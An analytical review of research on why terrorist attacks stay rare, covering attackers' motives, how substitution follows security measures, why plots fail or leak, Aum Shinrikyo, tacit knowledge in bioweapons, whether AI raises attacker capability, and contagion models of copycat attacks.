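If terrorists choose their targets for political effect, they seem to choose badly. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, the political scientist Max Abrahms (2006) identified 42 political aims among the 28 groups on the US State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations. The groups had achieved three of these aims, or 7 per cent. Including aims on which they had made limited progress raises the figure to 17 per cent. Economic sanctions, which scholars consider a weak tool, succeed 34 per cent of the time, according to the study that Abrahms calls the most authoritative.

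He then separated the groups by whom they mostly attacked. His data give the following results.

| Main targets | Aims over territory achieved | Other aims achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Military or diplomatic | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Civilian | 0 of 3 | 0 of 25 |

Abrahms argued that governments judge what a group wants by the effects of its attacks. When a group kills civilians, governments conclude that the group wants to destroy their society, even if it is only asking for territory, so they see no point in making concessions.

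His sample is too small to be conclusive. Two of the three successes belong to Hezbollah and the third to the Tamil Tigers, whom the Sri Lankan army destroyed in 2009. Groups that mainly attacked civilians also tended to want things that no group in the sample obtained. The fairest comparison is limited to territorial aims, and the sample includes only eight.

Other researchers had concluded the opposite. Robert Pape counted six successes in 11 campaigns of suicide terrorism between 1980 and 2003. Abrahms replied that ten of these campaigns were against the same three countries, and that some of the successes Pape counted were small concessions, such as Israel's release of a Hamas leader from prison.

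Abrahms also left out publicity, though he accepts that terrorists often get it. Palestinian terrorists killed 11 members of the Israeli team at the 1972 Munich Olympics, and 18 months later the United Nations invited Yasser Arafat to speak. An attacker who wants a large audience can succeed on the day of the attack.

Two years later, *What Terrorists Really Want* (Abrahms, 2008) went further and argued that people take part in terrorism mainly to form close bonds with other terrorists. As evidence, Abrahms listed seven habits that make little sense for people pursuing political goals. Terrorist groups attack civilians although it doesn't work, pass up chances to become peaceful political parties, and reject generous compromises. They keep changing their demands, often leave their attacks unclaimed, fight rivals who share their platform, and carry on after their grievance has gone. Schneier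 summarised the list for a wider audience in *The Seven Habits of Highly Ineffective Terrorists*.

This undermines part of Abrahms's 2006 argument, which measured success against the groups' stated aims because he thought they reliably showed what the groups wanted. If the demands keep changing and the members mostly want companionship, a group that doesn't achieve its demands has failed less than that measure suggests.

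In *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern builds on Abrahms's work and describes terrorism as a way of socialising or seeking status. Gwern cites a count of 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006, of which only 4 per cent obtained their demands. Colombian insurgents who stayed until their groups demobilised did so partly for the company and because membership made them feel important. Fighters for al-Qaeda in Iraq gave up at least half of their expected lifetime income, so money does not explain their choice. Some recruits seem to become freedom fighters or martyrs to gain an identity, with little thought about whether the cause deserves it.

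Gwern also argues that groups trying to do the most damage possible would behave differently. This assumes that more damaging attacks are as easy as they look. If they are hard, a group could be trying to do as much damage as possible and still do very little.

The main reply is that a strategy can make sense for a group's leaders even when it looks self-defeating from outside. In *What Makes Terrorists Tick*, Chenoweth, Miller and colleagues (2009) welcomed Abrahms's criticism of the standard model but thought he had overreached. They argued that relations between a group's leaders and its constituents could explain all seven habits.

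Kydd and Walter had already set out a theory of this kind in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006). They treat terrorism as costly signalling, meaning that a weak group shows how far it will go by doing something that a bluffer would not. They distinguish five strategies:

- Attrition is an attempt to convince an enemy that its policy will go on costing lives.
- Intimidation is meant to convince a population that the group can punish disobedience and that the government cannot stop it.
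- Provocation is meant to draw the government into indiscriminate reprisals.
- Spoiling is an attempt to wreck peace talks by making the moderates on one's own side look untrustworthy.
- Outbidding is a contest with rival groups to look the most committed.

The last two are directly relevant to Abrahms's list. A group trying to wreck peace talks will naturally reject a compromise, and groups that share a platform have good reason to fight each other if they compete for the same supporters.

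The theory may explain too much, because its supporters can match most attacks to one of the five strategies after the fact. It can be tested only if they predict which groups will use which strategy.

Leaders and members may also want different things. A young man can join for friendship while his commander chooses targets to derail an election or a treaty. Terrorists may still care about politics despite their poor record of achieving political goals. They may sincerely believe in a method that fails, and gamble on it because they see no better one. Gwern cites research by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that non-violent campaigns were more likely to win concessions. Chenoweth evidently believed both that violence works badly and that the people who use it are being strategic.

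Both theories explain organisations better than lone actors, who have no comrades to bond with and usually no one to negotiate for them. Some lone actors may still want to impress a community they know only online, or to be remembered by it.

The two theories also predict different responses to better tools. Leaders who use violence as leverage would adopt a deadlier method if they thought the gains would outweigh the lost support. People who joined for companionship would have less reason to adopt it, particularly if it meant months of solitary technical work.

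### When one target becomes harder to attack

American airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply over the next three years. Enders and Sandler (1993) asked whether hijackers had given up or switched to other kinds of attack. They used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 and a statistical model in which the number of each kind of attack can depend on recent numbers of the others. They then checked whether the counts shifted when a new security measure was introduced.

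They found that the detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats, but that other hostage-takings and assassinations rose. Economists call this substitution. According to the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It’s All About Resources*, other complex attacks such as kidnappings replaced hijackings about one for one, so the detectors changed the kind of incident without reducing the number. Fortifying American embassies had a similar effect. Sandler told the NSF that attacks on the buildings fell, while assassinations of officials and soldiers outside them rose.

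Attackers neglected some of their other options while hijacking worked and took them up when hijacking became harder, so it is hard to believe that they had simply failed to notice them. An unused option may therefore be one that attackers know about and will turn to if they have to.

However, they did not switch to whatever would kill the most people. Hijackers take hostages to bargain with or to get attention, and kidnapping serves both purposes. Attackers seem to switch mostly between attacks that serve the same purpose, so they may leave an attack unused, however easy it is, if it serves none of their purposes.

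The finding is also based on organised groups in the 1970s and 1980s, which could retrain their members and try again. It may not hold for a lone actor with one familiar place in mind. Becker thought guarding prominent targets would do little against such people, because most of them already attack somewhere local and unprotected.

Substitution can also work in the other direction, when a tool makes some kind of attack easier. Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack in some country, and one of them tries an unfamiliar kind. If a new tool leads four others to switch to it, there are still 100 attempts, so a forecaster who watched only the total would miss the fivefold rise in attempts of the unfamiliar kind. Whether more people die depends on how deadly the new attacks are compared with the ones they replaced.

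### Groups that do want mass death

Some attackers do want as many deaths as possible. They are the hardest test for the idea that motive keeps attacks small, and they fall into several types.

None of the 42 aims in Abrahms's sample is killing for its own sake, though seven are the destruction of Israel. Abrahms recorded political aims, so we can't tell from his list how much a group enjoyed killing or how many deaths it thought it needed. Al-Qaeda had political aims and still killed nearly 3,000 people in a day. Jihadists had wanted for years to kill that many people. Jenkins wrote in 2001 that the bombers of the World Trade Center in 1993 had intended to kill thousands but killed six, and that a later plot against 12 airliners failed. Al-Qaeda carried out the worst terrorist attack on record, although it was responsible for only a tiny share of attacks worldwide.

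Apocalyptic cults seldom attack strangers, even when their members are ready to die. A few have tried to hasten the end of the world. The best known is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995. But most of the mass deaths in such movements have been among their own members. More than 900 people died at the Peoples Temple settlement in Jonestown, Guyana, in 1978, and 39 members of Heaven's Gate killed themselves in California in 1997.

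Militant accelerationists are extremists, mostly neo-Nazis, who want to speed up the collapse of society so that they can build a new one. Almost any mass killing could serve that purpose, but they have attacked people they see as enemies. The gunman who killed 51 people in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 chose mosques, and the one who killed ten people in Buffalo in 2022 chose a supermarket in a mainly Black neighbourhood.

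The organised networks have killed fewer people than these two men, who acted alone. Members or associates of Atomwaffen Division, an American neo-Nazi group, killed five people in 2017 and 2018. Two of the victims belonged to the group, and two were the parents of a killer's girlfriend. The Terrorgram Collective, an online network, praised mass killers and urged others to copy them. The US government designated it a terrorist organisation in January 2025 and attributed attacks to its followers, including a shooting that killed two people outside an LGBT bar in Bratislava in 2022.

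Nihilistic networks have the weakest connection to any political aim. The FBI uses the term "nihilistic violent extremism" for crimes that people commit out of hatred for society and a wish to see it collapse. The best-known network, 764, began online in 2021, and its members mostly coerce children into hurting themselves or producing sexual images. By spring 2025 the FBI was investigating more than 250 people connected with 764 and similar networks, more than ten times Jenkins's count of homegrown jihadist attackers. But it was investigating most of these suspects for abusing individuals, not for planning mass murder.

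Even nihilists can be selective about their targets. In May 2025, a man who objected to human life itself bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He chose a place that helps people have children, although his views would seem to make any crowd a suitable target. The explosion killed only the bomber and injured four other people.

Nobody has a reliable count of people who want mass death for its own sake, partly because online networks have no fixed membership. Only a handful of organisations in half a century seem to have both wanted to kill thousands of strangers and made a serious attempt. Their choice of targets does little to protect the public. If their attacks have mostly killed far fewer people than they hoped, it must be because the attacks were hard to carry out or because someone stopped them.

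## The attacks are harder than they look

An attack that sounds easy usually exists only as a plan, in which every step works the first time and nobody notices. In 2010 Schneier called terrorism easy for a loner. But after two brothers bombed the Boston Marathon in April 2013, he said in Quartz's *The right reaction to the Boston Marathon explosions* that "it's really hard to pull it off" and that people get their ideas about terrorism from films.

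### Mistakes and missing practice

Small risks of failure add up over a long plan. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of working, and one failure ends the attempt. The plan then works about 11 per cent of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times). Making one step certain raises this only to 13 per cent, but improving every step to 90 per cent raises it to 35 per cent. For a long plan, a tool that solves one step may therefore matter much less than one that helps slightly with every step. A simple attack has fewer steps, so either tool has less to improve.

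An attacker with enough time can repeat a step that went wrong. But people usually learn difficult work by doing it many times, and would-be attackers can rarely practise without hurting themselves or giving themselves away. In *Analysing the Processes of Lone-Actor Terrorism*, Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues (2016) studied 98 plots by one to three people in 30 European countries from 2000 to 2014. In one plot, a man injured himself so badly while testing a device that he had to be airlifted to hospital. His injuries aroused suspicion, and a search of his home turned up more devices.

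Written instructions were a poor substitute for practice. Twenty-one of the perpetrators had downloaded training manuals, mostly on explosives. Ten of them later carried out bombings, and only Breivik's, in Oslo, directly killed anyone. Ellis and colleagues wondered whether the manuals were accurate, though unskilled readers could have had the same results with accurate ones.

Training did seem to help. Perpetrators with military experience killed an average of 2.29 people each, compared with 1.47 for the others. The second average falls to 0.68 without Breivik, who had no military training, so the size of the difference depends heavily on whether he is counted. The authorities also stopped only 18 per cent of those with military experience, against 36 per cent of the rest.

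### Leaks and arrests

Many attackers reveal what they are thinking or planning, which researchers call leakage. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) examined 55 lone actors in Europe and North America. Of these, 86 per cent had told others about their extremist convictions, 58 per cent had made others suspect that they might be up to something violent, and 26 per cent had revealed specific plans. Only 26 per cent had taken steps to keep their plot secret. Preparations typically began months or even years before the attack, so other people had plenty of time to notice.

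These rates are probably too high for lone actors in general. Schuurman and colleagues mostly chose the cases with the most information about preparations, and people who talk leave more information behind. Ellis and colleagues found that 46 per cent of their 120 perpetrators had leaked. About a fifth of those appear to have shared details of the attack, which is roughly one in ten of all the perpetrators.

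A leak is also easier to recognise after an attack than before it, since far more people make threats than carry them out. The most dangerous attackers may be the ones who keep quiet. Schuurman and colleagues cite Breivik and Ted Kaczynski, the American serial bomber known as the Unabomber, as examples.

Leaks and police work stop many more plots than the plotters' own mistakes do. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) covers 121 plots since 1993. Police, relatives or members of the public at least partly foiled about 99 of them (82 per cent), while the plotters made a mistake or changed their minds in only 16. Only 15 plots succeeded completely, meaning that the attackers did what they had planned, however many people it killed. Ten more succeeded in part.

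More plots reach the final stage in counts that cover other ideologies. In the European Union, completed attacks outnumbered foiled ones in both 2024 and 2025, according to the *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2025* (2025) and *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026), for which the police agency Europol collects figures from member states. ISD's American count for 2025 is split almost evenly between completed and foiled attacks.

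| Count | Attacks and plots | Foiled | Failed | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, lone actors and small cells, 2000–2014 (Ellis and colleagues) | 98 | 26, including any that failed before launch | | 72 |
| European Union, 2024 (Europol) | 58 | 19 | 5 | 34 |
| European Union, 2025 (Europol) | 45 | 20 | 3 | 22 |
| United States, 2025 (ISD) | 74 | 35 | counted with attacks | 39 |

An attack can be carried out without killing or injuring anyone. Of the European lone-actor plots, 76 per cent killed nobody and 58 per cent injured nobody. The 22 completed attacks in the European Union in 2025 killed six people in total. Half of the attacks were left-wing or anarchist, and these mainly targeted buildings and vehicles.

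Failures might be more common if the police waited longer. In the American jihadist data, 61 of the 114 plots with enough information came to light as soon as the plotters communicated their intent. Investigators let 12 of these run to the final stage, and in most of those cases undercover officers supplied weapons that did not work. Nobody knows how many of those plotters could have got a working weapon by themselves.

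Recruiting help is also risky for attackers, because any accomplice might talk or turn out to be an informant. START found that true lone actors were behind only 14 per cent of jihadist plots, but that 63 per cent of those who were or might have been lone actors had at least some success. The definition partly explains this success rate, because it excludes anyone who met a supposed fellow believer in person, and therefore many of the people undercover officers caught. Still, Schuurman and colleagues cite American research in which groups carried out about three times as many preparatory acts as lone actors, and the authorities might notice any of those acts.

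This dilemma is harder to avoid in more demanding attacks, because one person is less likely to have all the skills. An AI system that replaced an accomplice could ease it, but asking a machine for help can also leave a trail. Europol reports that in September 2025 the internet searches of two young men in Belgium led to their detection before they could attack a prominent public figure.

### Aum Shinrikyo

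Aum Shinrikyo shows how hard some attacks are even when the police barely interfere. The fullest account of the cult's weapons work is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Before this, apparently nobody had questioned key members in any detail about the biological programme. Much of what follows comes from *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, a summary by Bleek, a researcher who had worked on the early stages of the study.

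The cult grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Asahara at first predicted an apocalypse that his followers would avert, and later taught that they should bring it about. The change seems to have followed the parliamentary election of 1990, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

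Aum was also willing to spend millions on weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral research in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly released what it hoped were deadly biological agents in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, nobody fell ill, not even the members who accidentally exposed themselves.

Bleek calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that there were several obstacles and any one of them would probably have been enough to cause it. This is to be expected when an attack requires many uncertain steps. Asahara instead decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his away from weapons that worked.

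The cult was also developing chemical weapons, which eventually replaced its biological ones. Several of its attempts to assassinate individuals with them failed, but a nerve agent attack in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 killed eight people. Another, on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killed 13 and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. This was a small result after about five years of work for a group that wanted to start an apocalypse.

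Many of Aum's difficulties came from how it was organised. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks themselves, and their priorities followed Asahara's whims. They had short attention spans and liked science fiction, and several travelled to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's papers for information on earthquake machines.

Secrecy also hindered the cult's weapons work. When police arrested three leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. A Lawfare summary of the CNAS study describes secrecy and hierarchy as "self-limiting", because they sometimes kept such groups from using materials within their reach.

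Yet the cult kept trying, and it had time to learn because its failures had few consequences. Lawfare notes that the police had evidence of chemical weapons production, but no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas. On another occasion, neighbours complained about a foul smell from a cult building, and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

Aum's record is better evidence of difficulty than a count of foiled plots, because nobody arrested its members while they were still planning. But it is a single, very unusual case. Bleek thinks the cult's bungling mattered about as much as the task's difficulty, and that a later group might be less inept. He also warns that a group may fail several times before it succeeds. However, few groups are likely to have as much money or to go as long without police interference.

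### Tacit knowledge

In 2008 an American commission on weapons of mass destruction predicted that an attack, most likely biological, would happen by 2013. *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja, 2015) traces the prediction to a standard account in which dangerous organisms are everywhere and scientific advances keep reducing the skill needed to work with them. Adalja admits to giving that account in many lectures. No mass-casualty biological attack followed, which could mean that such attacks are harder than the account implies or that few people wanted to carry one out.

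The best-known critic of the standard account is Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University. She argued in *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012) that a programme can gather the right information and experts and still fail, because success also depends on less tangible things. She develops the argument in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015) through the state programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa, as well as Aum.

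*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of the book with her reply, describes three assumptions that the book disputes. The first is that getting the material is the main hurdle for biological weapons, as it is for nuclear weapons. Living organisms change and react to how people handle them, so skill matters more. The second is that written documents contain everything a reader needs to repeat the work. The third is that modern equipment lets unskilled people do what once took an expert.

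Ben Ouagrham-Gormley divides tacit knowledge into two kinds. The first could be put into words, but nobody has thought to write it down, so it usually passes from person to person. The second is unconscious or too complicated to explain, and people acquire it only by working together for a long time. For example, a controversial 2012 influenza paper was eight pages long but rested on ten years of preparation and four years of research by a large team.

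Such knowledge is easily lost. The American and Soviet programmes both suffered delays and repeated failures when they moved production between sites or teams, and Aum lost some of its skill when it moved work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. How well a programme shares knowledge also depends on its managers. In the Soviet Union, rigid planning and secrecy led some staff to fake their results.

Still, the Soviet programme later produced biological agents by the ton, so a determined state could overcome the barriers. Four of the five cases are state programmes, which makes them an imperfect guide to terrorists. States wanted to make weapons on a military scale, and that is harder than what a terrorist might attempt, but they also had laboratories and budgets that no terrorist has.

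The main reply is that newer tools and services have reduced the need for such skill. The sociologist Lynn Eden admired the book but pointed out that it does not cover the gene-editing method CRISPR, which scientists introduced when the book was nearly finished. Automation and standard components were also taking over work that biologists once did by hand. Eden asked which skills the new methods would still require and how often those methods would go wrong, but did not answer either question.

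Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that new technologies, including AI, create new problems that take new expertise to solve, according to a summary of an interview with her (George Mason University, 2024). Many laboratory tools have done so. But a tool can create new problems and still make the whole task easier, so her argument does not settle how much skill is still needed.

AI also differs from a manual because a user can describe what went wrong and ask why. That could supply some of the knowledge that people can explain but seldom write down. AI is less likely to replace skills learned through hands-on practice, or to make a distrustful, badly run group work well together. Researchers have begun to run trials that measure how much AI helps people with laboratory work.

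### If capability was the limit

If a lack of capability has kept attacks rare, AI that supplies it should make them more common. Uri Klempner argues this in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (2026), an article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET). He holds that a lack of capability has limited mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation has, because anyone can want to cause harm but carrying it out takes knowledge. He may be right, but his employer, the AI safety company Alice, has a commercial interest in the danger he describes.

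He thinks AI could help attackers by diagnosing mistakes that a manual cannot, and by acting as a partner and mentor to people who have neither. He cites a study in which 53 per cent of lone actors were socially isolated.

Klempner also proposes a rule that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort doubles. Taken literally, the rule makes the number who finish inversely proportional to the effort, so a tool that cut the effort to a tenth would produce ten times as many finishers. He gives no evidence for the rule, and it cannot hold without limit, because the finishers cannot outnumber the people who start. A tenfold increase is possible only if at least nine in ten currently give up.

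For CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), his view fits the record well. Aum had intent, money and years to work, and its biological programme still harmed nobody. Bleek knows of only one other attempt by a non-state actor to make and spread biological weapons of the same kind, the anthrax letters of 2001. The FBI attributed those to a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who would have had the expertise Aum lacked.

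The small number of attempts is harder to interpret. If many people wanted such weapons and lacked only the skill, we might expect many failed attempts. There may be few attempts because few people want these weapons, or because, as Schuurman and colleagues argue, most people cannot stay motivated without some sense that their plan is feasible. Capability is clearly one limit on the use of these weapons, but we cannot tell from the record how many more people would try if they had the capability.

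Simple attacks on crowds are also rare, even though they need almost no skill. CSIS's *Jihadist Terrorism in the United States* counts 740 terrorist attacks and plots of all kinds in the United States between January 1994 and January 2025, or about 24 a year. The European Union had 45 attacks and plots in 2025, or one for every ten million inhabitants. Europol says most involved lone actors or small cells, who often used simple methods against poorly protected targets.

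The European data on lone actors give a rough idea of how many more deadly attacks there could be if attackers had better tools. About 24 of the 98 plots killed somebody. If all 98 had, there would have been about four times as many deadly attacks, but still fewer than seven a year among about 500 million people. Any further increase would require more people willing to attempt an attack.

Klempner could reply that even a simple attack takes planning, nerve and the ability to keep a secret, and that an AI that encourages the attacker might supply some of these. This reply would stretch "capability" to cover much of what other researchers call motivation. His argument about troubleshooting would also no longer apply, because driving into a crowd doesn't involve experiments that can fail and need explaining.

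A more plausible version of his view is that capability limits the kind of attack people attempt more than the number of people who attempt one. Europol suggests that simple attacks may reflect inexperience or having no network to provide resources and guidance, and it warns that modern technology is lowering the barriers to more sophisticated attacks. As those barriers fall, some people who now choose simple attacks might try more ambitious ones, and the first sign might be more failed or foiled attempts at technically demanding attacks.

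## The idea has to spread: imitation and copycat attacks

A shortage of willing attackers, a preference for other targets and the difficulty of the work can all keep an attack rare, but they do not easily explain why an attack that anyone could have carried out for decades suddenly becomes common. Davis Kingsley offered an explanation in *Terrorism, Tylenol, and dangerous information*, a May 2018 post listed in GreaterWrong's *Information hazards* index. He pointed out that factories had been mass-producing lorries for about a century and that terrorism was older still, yet terrorists had only recently begun to drive into crowds with any frequency. In his view, attackers carry out existing plans fairly well but seldom think of new ones, and they had not thought of this one until somebody showed that it worked and many others copied it.

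His other example was the 1982 poisoning of the painkiller Tylenol, which he thought started a period of product tampering. If he was right, some attacks are rare only because nobody has set an example, and they could quickly become more common even if people's motives and abilities stay the same.

### Vehicle attacks

Some people had thought of attacking the public with vehicles much earlier. *Update on Vehicle Rammings* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2025) traces deliberate attacks back to 1964 and lists 324 worldwide up to July 2025. Of these, 270 took place in 2013 or later, so the average rose from about one a year before 2013 to about 21 a year since.

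Part of the increase must come from better records, because an attack in a small town in 1975 is hard to find now. But the rate could have been constant only if Jenkins and Butterworth missed about 1,000 early attacks. So Kingsley was right that vehicle attacks became much more common, but wrong that nobody had thought of them before.

The increase in vehicle attacks came in waves. Miller and Hayward (2019), in *‘I did my bit’*, collected 125 attacks from 1999 to 2017 and found only scattered cases until 2014. The first wave was in Israel and the West Bank, where attacks peaked in 2015. The second was in Western Europe and North America, which had 32 attacks in 2017, compared with ten in Jerusalem and the West Bank. In 2016 vehicle attacks caused just over half of all terrorism deaths in Western countries, mainly because one man killed 86 people in Nice that July. Veilleux Lepage (2019) also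 counted 125 attacks, but from 1987 to 2018 and only those with a political, economic, religious or social aim.

Several earlier events could have started a wave but did not. After the vehicle attack at the University of North Carolina in March 2006, which prompted Kurzman's book, there was another in San Francisco in August, but few followed. An al-Qaeda magazine encouraged vehicle attacks in 2010, but more than four years passed before the first prominent ones in Western cities. Islamic State's magazine took up the subject only in November 2016, four months after the Nice attack. Miller and Hayward conclude that the propaganda may have helped promote the idea but did not cause the waves.

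They also doubt that better security elsewhere pushed terrorists towards crowds in the street. Governments had been protecting airports and city centres since the 1970s, so better security cannot explain the timing of the change. They prefer to explain it by imitation, an idea they take from Gabriel Tarde, a nineteenth-century French sociologist who regarded imitation as the basic process of social life.

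The best evidence for imitation is that vehicle attacks spread between enemies. On 19 June 2017 a man with no history of extremism drove into a group of Muslims outside a mosque in London, killing one of them. He called it revenge for the jihadist attack on London Bridge 16 days earlier. Jihadist ideology could not have persuaded him to do this, so he could have got the idea from news of jihadist attacks.

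It is harder to tell whether imitation produced more attackers or only changed how they attacked. The wave in Israel and the West Bank was part of a larger outbreak of violence, much of it stabbings, during stalled peace talks and disputes over a holy site in Jerusalem. The Western wave coincided with Islamic State's appeals to its supporters. Many of these people might have attacked anyway and taken only the method from the news. But in about 77 per cent of the attacks that Jenkins and Butterworth found in richer countries, the attacker had no known motive or seemed mentally disturbed, so the politics of the period explains only part of the increase.

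Miller and Hayward expected the wave of vehicle attacks to fade and another kind of attack to take its place, according to the University of Kent's *Rise in vehicle attacks a ‘social virus’ spread by media networks*. Deaths from vehicle attacks did fall, from more than 60 a year in 2017 and 2018 to 19 in the first nine months of 2019, according to the Mineta Transportation Institute's *Vehicle Ramming Attacks Fall in 2019* (2019). Jenkins and Butterworth could not say at the time whether countermeasures had worked or a fad had passed. The method remained in use, though, and their later count includes 27 attacks and 76 deaths between November 2024 and July 2025.

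### Product tampering

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after somebody poisoned packs of Tylenol in shops. Nobody has been convicted of the murders. The US Food and Drug Administration received about 270 reports of suspected tampering over the following month, but judged only about 36 genuine. A few later cases of tampering killed people, including three in 1986. Manufacturers introduced packaging that shows when somebody has opened it, and Congress made tampering a federal crime.

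This fits Kingsley's account fairly well, with two qualifications. First, most of the reports came from worried customers or hoaxers, so there were several times more reports than actual crimes. Second, the idea was not new. In 1978 a group that claimed to support the Palestinians said it had poisoned Israeli oranges on sale in Europe, and several people fell ill. Newspapers in many countries covered the story, but nothing on the scale of 1982 followed.

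Australia had a similar scare in September 2018, four months after Kingsley's post. Shoppers in Queensland found tampered strawberries, and within about ten days all six states had reports. Police had logged roughly 200 reports by November. Imitators, including children, were behind some of them, and others were false. Queensland police attributed 15 of 77 reports to hoaxes or mistaken complaints. Nobody died, but growers had to destroy large amounts of fruit. Prosecutors charged a former farm supervisor over the first cases but dropped the charges in 2021.

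The speed of the scare suggests that news coverage spread it, because the news reached all six states in those ten days and no new tool or grievance did. But the imitation took almost no effort and mostly did little harm, so it is weaker evidence about people prepared to kill.

### How researchers measure contagion

A cluster of attacks does not prove that one led to another, because random events cluster too. If 12 attacks fell on random dates in a year, the chance of exactly one in each month would be about one in 19,000. Almost every such year would have some months with no attacks and some with two or three, which a newspaper reader could easily mistake for a wave.

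Researchers therefore compare the real dates with a self-exciting model, also called a Hawkes process, in which each event raises the chance of another for a time. Seismologists use the same kind of model for earthquakes and their aftershocks. A common version is

*λ(t) = μ + Σ nβe^(−β(t − tᵢ))*

Here λ(t) is the expected rate of events at time t, and μ is the background rate of events that no earlier event prompted. Each earlier event, at time tᵢ, adds a term to the sum that is largest immediately after the event and then fades. On average, each event directly prompts n further events, with an average delay of 1/β. Researchers find the values of μ, n and β that make the observed dates most probable, then check whether the model fits clearly better than one with n = 0.

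Copycat attacks can prompt further copycat attacks. Suppose 100 attacks happen independently and each attack directly prompts an average of n = 0.3 more. The first 100 prompt 30, which prompt nine, which prompt about three, and so on. The total is 100/(1 − 0.3), or about 143.

| New events that each event prompts (n) | Total for every 100 independent events | Imitations as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
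| 0.3 | 143 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 99% |

As n approaches 1, the total grows without limit and small changes in n matter more. Raising n from 0.3 to 0.4 adds about 17 per cent to the total, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total. If n stays above 1, each round of imitation is on average larger than the last, until willing people run out, the public loses interest or the authorities intervene.

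A war or an election that provokes several attacks in a month leaves the same pattern of dates as imitation, so researchers need evidence beyond the model to tell them apart.

### Aircraft hijackings

Hijackings occurred for decades before they surged in the late 1960s. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, examined 1,101 attempts, the earliest in 1931. Landes, in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking*, reports only 19 outside the United States between 1961 and 1967, then 174 in the next five years. Jenkins and Butterworth count 28 worldwide in 1968 and 84 in 1969.

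In 1986 the sociologist Robert Holden applied a contagion model to hijackings in the United States between 1968 and 1972. Dugan and colleagues describe it as the most detailed study of hijacking contagion up to then. Holden separated hijackers who wanted transport, often to Cuba, from extortionists, who wanted money or made other demands. On average, each successful transport hijacking led to 0.75 further attempts, with a median delay of 60 days, and each successful extortion hijacking led to two, with a median delay of 44 days. Hijackers mostly copied hijackings of the same type, and Holden found that failed attempts prompted no imitation.

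Each success prompted two further attempts, but the epidemic did not grow without limit because many attempts failed. Holden attributed 85 per cent of extortion attempts to contagion, which implies that each attempt, successful or not, prompted about 0.85 more on average. On that figure, which is close to the threshold of 1 for unlimited growth, the total was nearly seven times what it would have been without imitation.

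Holden's result also links the success rate to the attempt rate. If only successes attract imitators, a tool that helps more attackers succeed will also lead to more attempts, even if everyone who uses it was already planning an attack. Better security would stop some attacks from succeeding and so also prevent the imitations they would have prompted.

Dugan and colleagues tested the idea on 828 hijackings around the world before 1986. They also found that new attempts became more frequent after several successes close together, but not after failures. They interpret this as a rational response to evidence that hijacking works. In November 1971, for example, a man using the name D. B. Cooper escaped with $200,000, and a series of hijackings for money followed. The study counted a hijacking as a success if the hijackers took control, reached their destination and avoided immediate arrest or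 death. By that definition the attacks of September 2001 failed, so these findings may not apply to terrorists who intend to die.

Passenger screening and a higher risk of capture helped end the hijacking epidemic. Dugan and colleagues report Landes's estimate that without these deterrents, the United States would have had between 41 and 67 more hijackings from 1973 to 1976, when only 11 took place. Hijacking had also become more dangerous for the hijackers. None of the 225 hijackers in 1968 and 1969 died, but 21 of 120 did in 1972. About 27 per cent of vehicle attackers have died, and Jenkins and Butterworth think that this risk may explain why vehicle attacks have not multiplied as hijackings did.

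Politics may also affect how such epidemics end. Hamilton and Hamilton (1983), in *Dynamics of terrorism*, fitted contagion models to international terrorism in 16 countries between 1968 and 1978. They found some evidence that outbreaks were easier to reverse in poorer and less democratic countries, and suggested repression might be the reason.

### Mass killings and school shootings

Researchers disagree much more about mass shootings. In *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015) fitted a self-exciting model to 176 American mass killings with firearms, each with at least four deaths, and to 188 school shootings. They estimated that each mass killing prompted an average of 0.30 more (plausible range 0.12 to 0.56) and each school shooting 0.22 more (0.10 to 0.42). In both cases the effect lasted 13 days on average.

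The effect is modest. School shootings in Towers and colleagues' data happened about once a month, so an average 13-day period would have about 0.4 of them, and one recent shooting adds about 0.14 to that. The researchers found no sign that imitators were especially likely to live near the original attack, which is what one would expect if imitators had learned of it from national news.

They did not find significant contagion among shootings with three deaths or fewer, and suggested that these are too common to attract as much attention. But their best estimate for these shootings was 0.28, almost the same as for mass killings, and it was insignificant only because it was more uncertain. The result is therefore weak evidence that contagion differs between the two.

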